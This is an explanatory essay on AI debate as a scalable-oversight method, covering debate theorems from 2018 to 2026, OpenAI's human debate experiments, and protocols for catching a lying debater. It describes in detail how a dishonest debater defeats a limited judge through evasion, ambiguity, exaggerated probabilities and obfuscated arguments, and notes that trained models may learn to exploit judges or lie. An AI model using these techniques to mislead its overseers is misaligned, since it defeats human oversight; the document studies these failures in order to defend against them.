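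### Proofs about the physical world

Critics of formal verification point to the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to check the computer design that helped the rover land, covering every permitted input. The tool could not show that the landing would succeed, because a defective transistor could still have caused a failure. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

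These critics mainly object to a more ambitious idea than debate theory: some researchers hope to prove claims about physical systems, for example that a DNA synthesiser cannot make a dangerous virus. Only some of the objections to this also apply to debate theorems.

| Objection to proofs about the physical world | Whether it applies to debate theorems |
|---|---|
| Proofs cover systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. | Yes, in another form. The theorems cover idealised judges and debaters, and someone has to show that real ones are close enough. |
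| Harm is too complex to model. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, one would have to simulate a human body. | Mostly no. Theorists leave the question of what is harmful to human judgement, but this only helps if people judge it well. |
| Nobody can collect enough data. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. | Not to the proofs, which need no physical measurements. Missing data can still prevent debaters from settling a question. |
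| AI systems capable of building the necessary models may arrive too late to help. | In part. Theorists have proved debate theorems without them, but debaters good enough to use the protocols may also arrive late. |
| A proof about a machine does not show that the machine in front of you matches the one in the proof. | Yes. Anyone can check a theorem, but a customer cannot tell from it how a company trained its model. |

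Some advocates of physical proofs reply that they want something narrower, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That proof would not require simulating a human body. The impossibility of modelling all possible harm is also a weak objection to the plans of UK AISI's alignment team, which does not aim for full verification.

### If time is short

A theorem could be true and relevant and still take too much of researchers' time. Wen and colleagues write that they have many more exciting research directions than researchers, so time spent on one direction is taken from the others. Leike adds that AI systems have begun to automate AI research, which may leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence. Someone who accepts this might want skilled people to work on methods that developers can apply to their next model, such as automated audits or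 better monitoring.

A coin game shows why this is attractive. Suppose you must say whether 21 tosses of a fair coin gave more heads or more tails, without seeing them. You could easily build a machine that reports each toss with a 1% chance of error, or you could try to build a perfect machine, with a 50% chance of finishing it in time. With the first machine, you are right about 97% of the time. If you try to build the perfect one and guess when it isn't ready, you are right 75% of the time.

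This depends on the errors being random. At 1% per toss, the first machine makes an average of 0.21 errors per game. About a third of games end 11 to 10, where one false report can change the answer. If each error changed the answer to a different one of those games, the machine would have the same error rate per toss but be right only 79% of the time, barely better than the gamble on the perfect machine. A theorist who expects training to produce models that look for the judge's weak points has these targeted errors in mind.

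The argument about time also has more direct replies. Researchers are not interchangeable, and a complexity theorist who works on debate might never have built audits anyway. The results from Chen and colleagues also suggest that work with a good benchmark may soon need fewer people. If an agent can do that work for $4 an hour, a person may be more useful where there is no benchmark. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an Anthropic researcher, argues that people should work on the hard parts now, partly because otherwise they won't know what to ask of an automated researcher, and partly because a race between developers may leave no time at the end.

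Automation could also make it less urgent for people to write proofs. Bowkis and colleagues give proving a mathematical result as an example of a task with clear success criteria, which is the kind of task that AI agents are likely to take over first. It would still be difficult to check whether the definitions are well chosen and whether the conditions describe anything real. The opportunity cost argument is therefore strongest against proofs that would take people many years, and against asking good experimenters to become theorists. It is weaker against a theorist spending a year looking for the right definitions.

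### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Researchers could in principle find answers to most of these questions, though perhaps not before they have to make decisions:

- Do methods that work on models people can supervise keep working on models they can't?
- Do the flaws that researchers plant in model organisms resemble the ones that would arise in more capable models?
- How often does training produce a model that looks for its judge's weak points, instead of one that makes scattered mistakes?
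- Can experimenters test the conditions of a debate theorem more easily than they can test safety itself?
- Will automated researchers become reliable on tasks without a benchmark before developers have to depend on them for those tasks?
- How much time is left, and what would the people now working on theorems do instead?

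## The first debate theorems and the problem of obfuscated arguments

The history of the debate theorems gives some evidence on whether theory can move closer to real systems. The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Experiments with people then showed how a liar can win when neither side has that power. In 2023, theorists proved a result that requires much less of the honest debater but covers fewer questions.

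### What a limited judge can learn from two players

In the simplest useful debate, each side makes one move. Suppose a town wants to know whether there is a site for a fire station from which an engine can reach every address within eight minutes. Debater A argues that there is and names a site. Debater B names an address, and the judge checks whether an engine can get there from A's site in time. If a good site exists, A can name it and B has no winning reply. If none exists, B can name an address that is out of reach from whichever site A chose. With 500 possible sites and 20,000 addresses, the judge checks one journey out of ten million.

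In logical notation, the question is whether ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question being debated, x is A's move, y is B's reply and H is the judge. The formula means that A has some move x for which the judge accepts A's case whatever B replies. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Irving and colleagues let the number of moves grow polynomially with the size of the question and allowed the judge to be any polynomial-time algorithm. They proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is such a judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

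PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Since the computer can reuse its memory, it may run for exponentially many steps. Suppose a computation runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps (about 10³⁰), but the contents of its memory always fit on a page, and A makes a false claim about how it ends. A must then write down the contents of the memory at the halfway point. A's account of at least one half must contain an error, so B picks a half with an error, A writes down the memory at its midpoint, and they repeat the process. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

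Debates of this kind can't decide problems outside PSPACE. A computer can work out who wins under best play by exploring the possible debates one at a time, storing only the current one.

Irving and colleagues also give the example of counting primes. There are 18 primes below 64. If A claims there are 19, A must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and might answer 11 below 32 and 8 from 32 to 63. The upper half has only 7, so B challenges that count. A must then split the upper half the same way, and after six halvings A may be defending the claim that 63 is prime. The judge only has to check a few additions and whether 63 is prime.

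B wins this debate by knowing the true count for every part of the range. That is easy for numbers below 64, but for numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no debater could carry out. The theorem avoids this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this assumption and did not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They wanted to show that a judge's limits need not restrict what the debaters can be rewarded for.

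The 2018 theorem covers only optimal play, but training would at best produce debaters that play nearly optimally. The halving trick also fails for processes with random steps, because a liar could choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result would almost never happen. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural protocol for such processes.

### Human debates at OpenAI

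A team at OpenAI tried debate with people in late 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes using short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, the other defended a wrong one by any means the rules allowed, and a judge who did not know the physics had to choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading.

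The early debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team therefore repeatedly ran debates, identified a way the dishonest side was winning, changed the rules to prevent it, and tried to break the new rules.

Early on, dishonest debaters evaded scrutiny by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them, or steering the conversation away from the weak part of their case. In response, the team divided the debate into rounds. In each round, each side made a few short claims and objected to the other's, and the next round dealt only with one disputed claim. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

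This exposed a problem with ambiguity, since a debater had only 250 characters to make an argument. In a debate about a melting iceberg with air inside it, a dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increased when the air escaped, making the water spill over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together or the ice alone. On one reading the displacement didn't increase, and on the other the increase didn't make the water spill over. The debater switched between the two readings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacked.

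The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew which part of the argument would be attacked. A dishonest debater who hasn't settled on one meaning risks contradicting a copy. Developers can copy an AI system, but the team could only imitate this with people, for example by returning to an earlier round and replaying the debate when an answer was surprising.

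Cross-examination helped in several practical examples, and Barnes and colleagues also had a proof that it extends the reach of idealised debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Like the 2018 theorem, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano list several later repairs in *Debate update* (2020). Dishonest debaters sometimes made only true claims that were misleading together, so the team let their opponents challenge whether the claims supported the answer. Some kept returning to the same point to prolong the debate, so the team deducted a little from a debater's score for choosing where the debate went next.

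A less obvious problem was that a debater trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate probabilities. If the honest debater gives an event a 98% chance and the dishonest one says 99.99%, the event happens 98% of the time, and each time the dishonest debater appears to have given the better forecast. The team replaced winning and losing with a score that debaters maximise on average by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

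The flaw they could not repair had already appeared in 2019, when Barnes argued both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that without friction both would squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, implied that one would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

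By the end of 2020 the team could deliberately produce obfuscated arguments, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could do so for every physics question they had been studying. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. The team worked with a small set of questions in one subject and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their results show that people can construct obfuscated arguments in ordinary language, but not how often these arguments would fool an expert.

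### A false claim that nobody can refute

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number of 2,048 binary digits whose factors nobody knows. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal the factors. Suppose A claims that it is prime. A divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, so 999,999 of these claims are true and one is false.

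B knows that one of the claims is false but not which. A debater who could always pick the right range could factor RSA-2048 by repeating the process on smaller and smaller ranges. If B guesses, B has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and A can then divide the chosen range again.

B can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. But B's own case relies on a long proof that the quick test works, and A can say that there must be a mistake in that proof. The protocol loses soundness if the judge accepts any argument in which the opponent can't point to a flaw, but it loses completeness if the judge rejects any argument that the opponent says has a flaw somewhere, because a liar can say this about a correct argument.

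Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate, because B could explain to the judge that factoring is hard and checking the proof is comparatively easy. The physics arguments worried them more, because there the honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the last claims.

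They also show how to build an obfuscated argument in formal logic. Let F be the false claim A has to defend. A chooses a statement P that, as far as either debater knows, is true with probability one half, and asserts both "P" and "if P, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If P is true, then "if P, then F" is false because F is false. If P is false, then "if P, then F" is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.

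A can defend each of the two assertions in the same way with a new statement, which gives four assertions, exactly one of them false. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 assertions, still with only one false. A judge who checks a hundred at random has about a one in ten thousand chance of finding it. In ordinary language the method is less exact, and A keeps choosing plausible sub-claims that have about an even chance of being true if A's answer is wrong.

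This undermines the debate about primes too once the debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and colleagues considered debaters who can count primes exactly in small ranges but only estimate the count in large ones. Suppose the full range has 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the debaters can count exactly in ranges of up to 2⁴⁰ numbers (about a trillion), and A overstates the total by 1,000. Whenever A has to split a range, A divides the exaggeration between the halves, so neither half is obviously wrong. There are 2⁶⁰ pieces small enough to count, and only about a thousand of them contain an error. B has to choose halves at random, so B's chance of reaching a piece with an error is around 10⁻¹⁵.

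Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, meaning those with a polynomial-length proof that a fast checker, which may use random numbers, can verify. A debater could therefore write out the whole argument, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could read all of it. But the original hope was that debate would let people trust conclusions whose full arguments were too long for anyone to write.

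### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a definition of success that limits the honest debater, but not the liar, to polynomial computation. They call a debate that meets this definition "doubly efficient" because the judge also does little work.

Their example is a review of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. A researcher writes instructions in ordinary language: search for studies, discard those with clear flaws in their methods, keep randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and run a particular statistical analysis. Some steps are mechanical, and others call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a flaw is clear. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the protocol has three steps:

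1. A carries out the instructions and writes down every step, predicting what a person would say wherever a step needs human judgement.
2. B carries out the same instructions and points to one step that A allegedly got wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and whatever it depends on, asking at most one question of the human-judgement oracle. A wins if the step is right, and B wins if it is wrong.

If A's answer is correct, A can write an accurate record, which contains no error for B to find. A wrong answer requires at least one wrong step in the record, and B can find it by redoing the work. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because it can't make a wrong step correct. If the instructions take T steps, each honest debater needs O(T log T) time, only slightly more than it takes to follow them. The judge needs at most one human answer, however long the record is.

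Obfuscated arguments don't arise here because B can evaluate every step. In the RSA-2048 example neither debater could evaluate the claims that A made.

People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which the oracle's answers are random. At each step A gives a probability, for example that three quarters of people would say a certain study has a clear flaw. The debaters draw the answer at random with that probability. To do this, each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, chosen by a copy of itself that can't see the other's number. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so the result is fair if either debater is honest. This stops a liar from choosing the random outcomes, a problem Irving and colleagues left open in 2018. B can stop the debate at any step by objecting to A's probability, and the judge then asks enough people to check whether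 it was about right.

The number of people depends on a quantity K, which measures how far small errors in the judgements can change the final answer. If each judgement's probability shifts by at most ε, the final probability shifts by less than Kε. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 1,000 clauses are. If each clause's chance of passing falls from 100% to 99.9%, the contract's chance falls from 100% to about 37%, so K is at least in the hundreds. Adding a majority vote on each clause to the instructions can reduce K, provided that most people agree about each clause.

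Errors of about 1/K in individual probabilities are small, but over many steps they can add up and change the final answer. The judge must therefore be able to detect an error that small in the disputed step, which takes O(K²) human answers, and the honest side wins with probability at least 60%. The number of answers doesn't grow with the task's length, T, as long as K stays fixed. If K grows as fast as the square root of T, the judge does no less work than by checking every step.

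A constant number of samples can still be very large. With the constants in the paper's description of the protocol, the judge takes about 20 million samples of the disputed step when K is 1, and four times as many when K is 2. These constants come from a proof and may be far larger than necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a slightly different version of the theorem in Lean, a proof-checking program, and advise readers to trust the constants in the Lean version if in doubt.

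### The problems it excludes

The 2023 theorems apply only to work that people could have checked by reading a complete record of it. The record may be far too long for anyone to want to read, but a debater must be able to write it. This requirement excludes the exponentially long computations in the 2018 theorem.

The paper also covers tasks where A must propose and then justify a solution, such as a plan for the caffeine review. But the theorem bounds the honest debaters' work only once they have the solution. It doesn't guarantee that A can find a good plan, or that a good plan has a justification people could check.

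*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up from the same team, considers an objection to the restriction. The objection is that human judgement and an AI system's processing are both computations, and on a standard hypothesis about computers, one can imitate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown. A record in human terms should therefore always exist and be only polynomially longer. The paper replies that "polynomially longer" may still be much too long. A model might answer a question quickly with heuristics learned from an enormous amount of text, while an explanation that doesn't rely on those heuristics could be about as long as the text itself.

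The natural remedy is to explain only the part in dispute. Suppose A solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which relies on a heuristic and would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full record has a million steps. A could instead write the short version and let B pick one step. A would then explain that step, and B would pick a step of the explanation for the judge to check, so A would write 2,000 steps in total.

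This makes obfuscated arguments possible again. A can include 1,000 steps that neither debater's heuristics can settle, exactly one of which is false. B then has to work through the explanation of every step, which again takes a million steps.

The follow-up suggests letting B challenge A to solve related problems that B has built around a secret answer. In the RSA-2048 case, B might multiply two large primes and ask A which range contains a factor of the product. If A can't answer, the judge learns that A couldn't have checked the original claims either. This works only for some kinds of problem.

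The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately on any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this may overestimate AI systems, and ask whether an approximate version of the assumption would be enough. They leave open whether debate works when the judge answers some questions wrongly.

### What the episode does for each side

Irving told 80,000 Hours that obfuscated arguments were "found first in empirics", which supports people who prefer experiments. The 2018 proof was correct, and its assumption about computing power was plainly unrealistic, but the proof didn't show how much that would matter. A few people discovered how a dishonest debater could exploit the assumption by debating questions about icebergs and pipes. They also found and fixed the problems with evasion and ambiguity through debates. An empiricist can add that the 2023 theorem avoids obfuscated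 arguments by excluding the cases in which they arise. Irving said in 2026 that there was still no good solution to them.

In Barnes and Christiano's slightly different account, Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier, when they noticed that optimal play can be computationally intractable. The new finding from the experiments was that people can often create such situations on purpose, in ordinary language, and that the result is hard to tell apart from honest argument.

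A defender of theory can also argue that, with experiments alone, the team might have kept changing the rules, as it had done to repair earlier flaws. Complexity theory explains why rule changes were unlikely to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. In the RSA-2048 case, B would need to be able to factor large numbers, and no instruction to the judge can give B that ability. Theorists then described a class of tasks in which the honest debater can always find the flaw. The problem matters beyond debate, since Irving expects that any method in which AI systems help to supervise themselves could meet the same obstacle.

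I would not, on this evidence, score the episode for one camp.

Some of the same people worked on both the theory and the experiments. Irving and Christiano wrote the 2018 paper with Amodei and worked on the experiments with Barnes, and Irving later co-authored the 2023 theorems. The experiments showed which unrealistic assumption to remove, and the later proofs showed what removing it would require. This history is a much better argument for doing theory alongside experiments than for doing theory alone.

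The usefulness of the 2023 repair depends on how many important tasks have a record that a debater could write and people could check. A judge can also trust a longer argument if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only when many of its steps are wrong, because checking steps at random would then reveal an error. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument short enough or robust enough to verify. Later protocols, including prover-estimator debate, rely on similar robustness, so this doubt applies to them too.

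## Debate protocols for arguments that tolerate small errors

A liar with an obfuscated argument wins because the honest debater has to find a mistake that neither side can locate. Two newer protocols drop this requirement. In prover-estimator debate, the honest side only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. In a protocol from 2026, the honest side checks parts at random, with odds that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each part. The tradeoff is that, under both protocols, the other debater can count on winning only with an argument that survives small errors in its parts.

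### Betting against the estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate in 2025 and revised it in 2026. Debater A, the prover, defends an answer, and Debater B, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. A answers yes or no, and B states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. A splits the claim into a few sub-claims. A also bets that B's probability was too low or too high, or declines to bet.
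3. B states how likely the sub-claims are to be true, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from B's probabilities decides which sub-claims count as true, and a rule agreed in advance turns these into a verdict on the claim. If B gave the claim 30% and the verdict is "true", A gains 0.7 for betting that B was too low and loses 0.7 for betting that B was too high.
5. A picks one sub-claim, and they repeat the process from step 2. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

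B loses whatever A gains, and later bets count more than earlier bets. A also gets a small opening reward if a draw from B's first probability matches A's answer.

Suppose A claims again that RSA-2048 is prime. B runs the quick test and gives the claim a probability of about zero, so A gets no opening reward. A then divides the possible factors into ten ranges that look equally likely to contain one, and claims separately that each range contains no factor. B replies that exactly one of these ten claims is false, with a 10% chance for each. This is consistent with B's first answer, because a single factor is enough to show the number isn't prime.

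To make money, A now has to know something about the factor that B doesn't. If A picks the third range and bets that B is too pessimistic about it, A wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. The opposite bet also averages zero, as does any bet on another range. A gains nothing by splitting the third range into ten smaller ones, because B gives each a 1% chance of containing the factor. Here A has to find the false claim, whereas in earlier protocols B lost if it failed to find it.

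Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for any dishonest A, not just one who hides a factor. For every A there is a B whose probabilities A can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. They start B with uniform probabilities. Whenever some betting strategy available to A makes a profit, they shift B's probabilities to remove the profit, and they show that only a limited number of shifts are needed. This B needs more computing power than A, but not vastly more if each split has few parts. The bound on B's size grows as 2^(3q) for a split into q parts, so they treat q as a small constant.

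Nobody could use this construction to train a model, since each shift requires comparing B's probabilities with the true answers. It shows that a good estimator of moderate size exists, but training would still have to find one.

The estimator, B, also needs access to the knowledge of the prover, A. If A has secretly factored the number and B hasn't, A can exploit the difference. The theorem therefore lets B use A's strategy as a subroutine. Irving said in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a short account of the protocol, that in practice A and B should be the same model or similar ones, and that the guarantee would fail if A were much stronger.

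### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

B could also abuse the power to doubt by assigning a low probability to every claim an honest A makes. A can respond by betting that B is too pessimistic, but whether A gains from the bet depends on the argument.

Suppose B's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the split into sub-claims ρ-stable if the probability those estimates imply for the main claim is then off by at most ρε, however B makes the sub-claims depend on each other.

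Suppose A claims that most of 99 papers support a drug, and 66 of them do. To make the claim false, B has to suppose that at least 17 of the 66 don't. B can choose a different 17 each time, but must still doubt each paper about a quarter of the time on average, so ρ is about 4. To lower the probability of the claim by 80 percentage points, B must therefore be off by about 20 points on at least one paper. If only 50 papers support the drug, B can lower the probability by the same amount by supposing an 80% chance that one of the 50, chosen at random, doesn't. B is then off by only 1.6 points on each paper, and ρ is 50.

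The rewards turn this difference into an incentive. Take a debate with one split, after which the judge decides. With ρ at 4, the opening reward is worth at most 1/16, the first bet counts for a quarter and the last bet counts in full. B gives a true claim a probability of 20%, which costs A 0.05 of the opening reward. There are then two obvious ways for B to continue:

- B tells the truth about the papers. The verdict is "true", and A's first bet wins a quarter of 0.8, which is 0.2.
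- B keeps the story consistent. A's first bet wins nothing on average, but B is now about 20 points off on some paper. A picks that paper, and the judge's answer earns A about 0.2.

Either way, B loses about 0.15 by lying. But if only 50 papers supported the drug and the rewards stayed the same, a consistent B would lose only 0.016 at the end after saving 0.05 at the start. The honest prover would be worse off because of a lie it could not punish.

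An honest A can therefore count on an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d rounds of splitting, provided that every split is ρ-stable and A knows the answer to every sub-claim. A dishonest A earns little even without stability, because B can doubt an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Buhl and colleagues say that the protocol returns no answer to a question with no stable argument, and that it wouldn't be very useful if this happened on a large share of the questions people care about.

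"Safe" here means that, up to a small error, A's average payoff against a good B can't exceed 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions that A answers correctly. Developers can compare this maximum with the payoff they observe. If A falls short, they know that training has not produced a reliably honest prover, though they still have to act on that information. They also need a good B, since a lying A can score well against a poor one.

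Barnes, who had run into obfuscated arguments in the OpenAI experiments, was impressed by the mathematics but thought it should not much change people's view of the problem. She had always seen it as a problem of completeness, since a judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every suspicious argument. In her view the new protocol did not solve the examples in her original post, and she called the paper's title "a bit misleading". That criticism seems fair. The protocol specifies precisely which honest arguments can still win, which the older advice to ignore suspicious arguments did not, but long and delicate honest arguments still lose.

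### Honest on average, if B can respond

The 2026 theorem gives an average-case guarantee. B's probabilities are right on average over a distribution of questions, but may be badly wrong about any one of them. In the RSA example, the true chance that the third range contains a factor is either zero or one, but B says 10%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspected that some averaging of this kind was unavoidable.

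The guarantee also holds at a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and chooses the best reply. At equilibrium, the leader has picked the strategy that does best when the follower replies this way. In prover-estimator debate, A leads and B follows. If A's arguments are stable and A knows the answers to all but a tiny fraction of questions, then A answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly at every such approximate equilibrium, where ε can be small if the other errors are small enough.

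This is weaker than saying that B has one strategy that beats every liar. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who sees the other's throw can always win, but no single throw beats all three. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other player does. Rock-paper-scissors has none, and the theorem doesn't give the estimator one, so if A changes strategy, B may have to change too.

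Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating B several times for each update to A, so that A always trains against something close to B's best reply. It is an open question whether ordinary training achieves this. Guan and Hou (2026) tried it with small language models in *When Debate Fails* and found that neither side learned to play well, but they did not take this as a refutation of the theory.

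### Checking one part at random

Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It has a worst-case guarantee and makes honesty a dominant strategy, so the averaging is unnecessary for this class.

A splits the claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. B can then show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, in which case A loses at once. Otherwise, B picks a sub-claim at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, and A has to defend it in the same way. After d rounds, the judge answers a single question, and A wins if the judge's answer matches A's.

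Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that has written a social science paper and has to defend a statistical assumption. The two sides, A and B, agree to accept the assumption if most of the sound papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and A says that 66 are sound and supportive. If the assumption lacks majority support, at most 49 papers can be both sound and supportive, so A has misreported at least 17 of the 66. B picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of finding a false report.

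If A claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false report may determine the outcome, and B would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets B object to this argument instead of checking it.

The number that separates these cases is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which theorists already used to study how many questions a checker must ask about an untrusted proof. To calculate it, give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. Every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition:

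ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where tᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights in every overturning set add up to at least 1.

B picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, where tᵢ is the sub-claim's weight and ρ is the total weight of all the sub-claims. If A's conclusion is false, A's errors form an overturning set, which has a weight of at least 1, so B picks one of the errors with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 alleged supporters, each has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The stability condition of prover-estimator debate uses the same ρ.

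| What A claims | False reports needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance that one check finds a false report, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the assumption | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 of 99 support it | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 of 99 support it | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 of 99 support it | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 99 | 1% |

The value of ρ depends on what A says about the sub-claims as well as on the rule. If A says that a 99-step proof is wrong and names the bad step, ρ is 1, because the proof could be correct only if A is wrong about that step. Under this protocol, refuting a long proof takes little work for a debater who knows where the mistake is, whereas defending one takes a lot.

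B only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, and doesn't have to be able to work out which of A's reports are false. A therefore gains nothing by obfuscating, and the guarantee holds even if A is far more capable than B, which is an advantage over prover-estimator debate. Finding the weights can be hard, since q sub-claims may have up to 2^q − 1 overturning sets, but for a simple rule such as majority, B can find the weights by symmetry.

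The judge must still be able to confirm that the sub-claims, if true, settle the main claim. An honest A must be able to find a suitable split and answer every part of it. If so, an honest A wins every time. A dishonest A loses each run with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever the question or A's strategy. Repeating the debate on the order of ρ^d log n times, where n is the size of the question, will almost certainly catch a false answer. Because an honest A never loses, a single loss is enough to reject A's answer, though with a human judge who occasionally makes mistakes, this rule would sometimes reject honest answers.

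Honesty is a dominant strategy for A because an honest A wins every time. For B, the claim depends on repeating the protocol. In a single run, a B who knew where the mistake was could do better than by picking at random, but after enough runs random picks already win almost every time.

Repetition also affects A's incentives. If the true answer has no stable argument, an honest A loses immediately, while a dishonest A can invent reports that look stable, such as 66 supporting papers when there are only 40, and may survive a single run. A model rewarded after one run could therefore learn to lie on such questions. With enough runs, both answers lose and the model gains nothing by lying. The protocol's safety on these questions therefore depends on doing enough runs or giving the model credit for declining to answer.

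### Who pays for the checking

Each run of the protocol ends with one question to the judge. If developers run it as written, people have to answer on the order of ρ^d log n questions to be nearly sure of catching a false answer. This can be far fewer than the q^d questions at the ends of all the branches. For example, with q = 99 papers at each split, ρ = 4 and d = 3 rounds, ρ^d is 64 and q^d is nearly a million.

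People don't necessarily have to do this work. Li and colleagues point out that the doubly-efficient protocol from 2023 would need only one human answer for the same problem, but the debaters would have to write out and examine all q^d branches. An intermediate option is for B to follow on the order of ρ^d random paths privately, use its predictions of human judgements to look for one that ends in a false report, and show the judge only that one. The debaters' computation would then replace most of the human work, but the result would depend on how accurately B predicts those judgements.

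Li and colleagues also prove that no other set of rules can lower the total. They treat an honest B and the judge as a single checker who sees the whole tree of sub-claims and can freely question both A and the human-judgement oracle. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker must ask the oracle at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions to be right 99% of the time.

The example of the 66 papers shows why. However the checker distributes its questions, sets of 17 papers receive 17/66 of them on average, so at least one set receives no more than that. A can misreport the papers in that set. A can hide errors in the same way at each further level, and the factors multiply.

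Under this bound, B and the judge together must consult human judgement, or a prediction of it, ρ^d times, but people may not have to answer that many questions themselves. The bound also applies to a given tree, so A may be able to reduce the number of consultations by finding a less sensitive argument for the same claim.

Irving hoped theory would reveal this kind of obstacle. A researcher who wants to handle more sensitive arguments now knows that rearranging the debate won't be enough as long as human judgement remains a black box. The proof relies on A being able to change the answers to a few questions without affecting any others, but real judgements are more connected. Someone who rejects one drug trial because the doctors knew who got the placebo will probably reject another with the same flaw. The theorem wouldn't apply to a protocol that exploited such regularities.

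Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, which the strongest classical proof techniques would require, but they do not rule out weaker assumptions about it. They also ask whether B could use its ability to solve the same problems as A, which their protocol does not use.

A second debater may be unnecessary when small errors can't change the conclusion. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove that a single untrusted model can convince a weak checker about a computation that consults an oracle, as long as changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers never changes the result. The checker tests only a sample of the answers. They consider this safer than debate, which in their view needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. Their protocols require the whole computation to be specified at the start, while debaters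 can work out their argument as they go, so neither approach covers everything the other does. Both check only a sample, which is likely to miss a single error.

### Which arguments are stable

These protocols seem best suited to literature reviews. If two thirds of the papers support a conclusion, a reader can find several bad ones without changing it. Many legal and scientific conclusions also rest on accumulated evidence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be a small constant for them.

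Stability protects the judge from a prover who misreports some of the papers, but not from a misleading literature. Suppose 66 papers are individually sound, but researchers who found no effect did not publish their results. B can check any paper and find nothing wrong, yet the majority still gives the wrong answer. The theorems assume that the majority of papers settles the question, and in this case that assumption is false.

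The same difficulty limits the main technique for making an unstable argument stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving propose supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote, as John von Neumann did to get reliable results from unreliable components. The vote adds little if the evidence all relies on the same faulty dataset, and the protocol doesn't check whether it does. So although safety doesn't require stability itself, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does require independent evidence if developers use voting to create stability.

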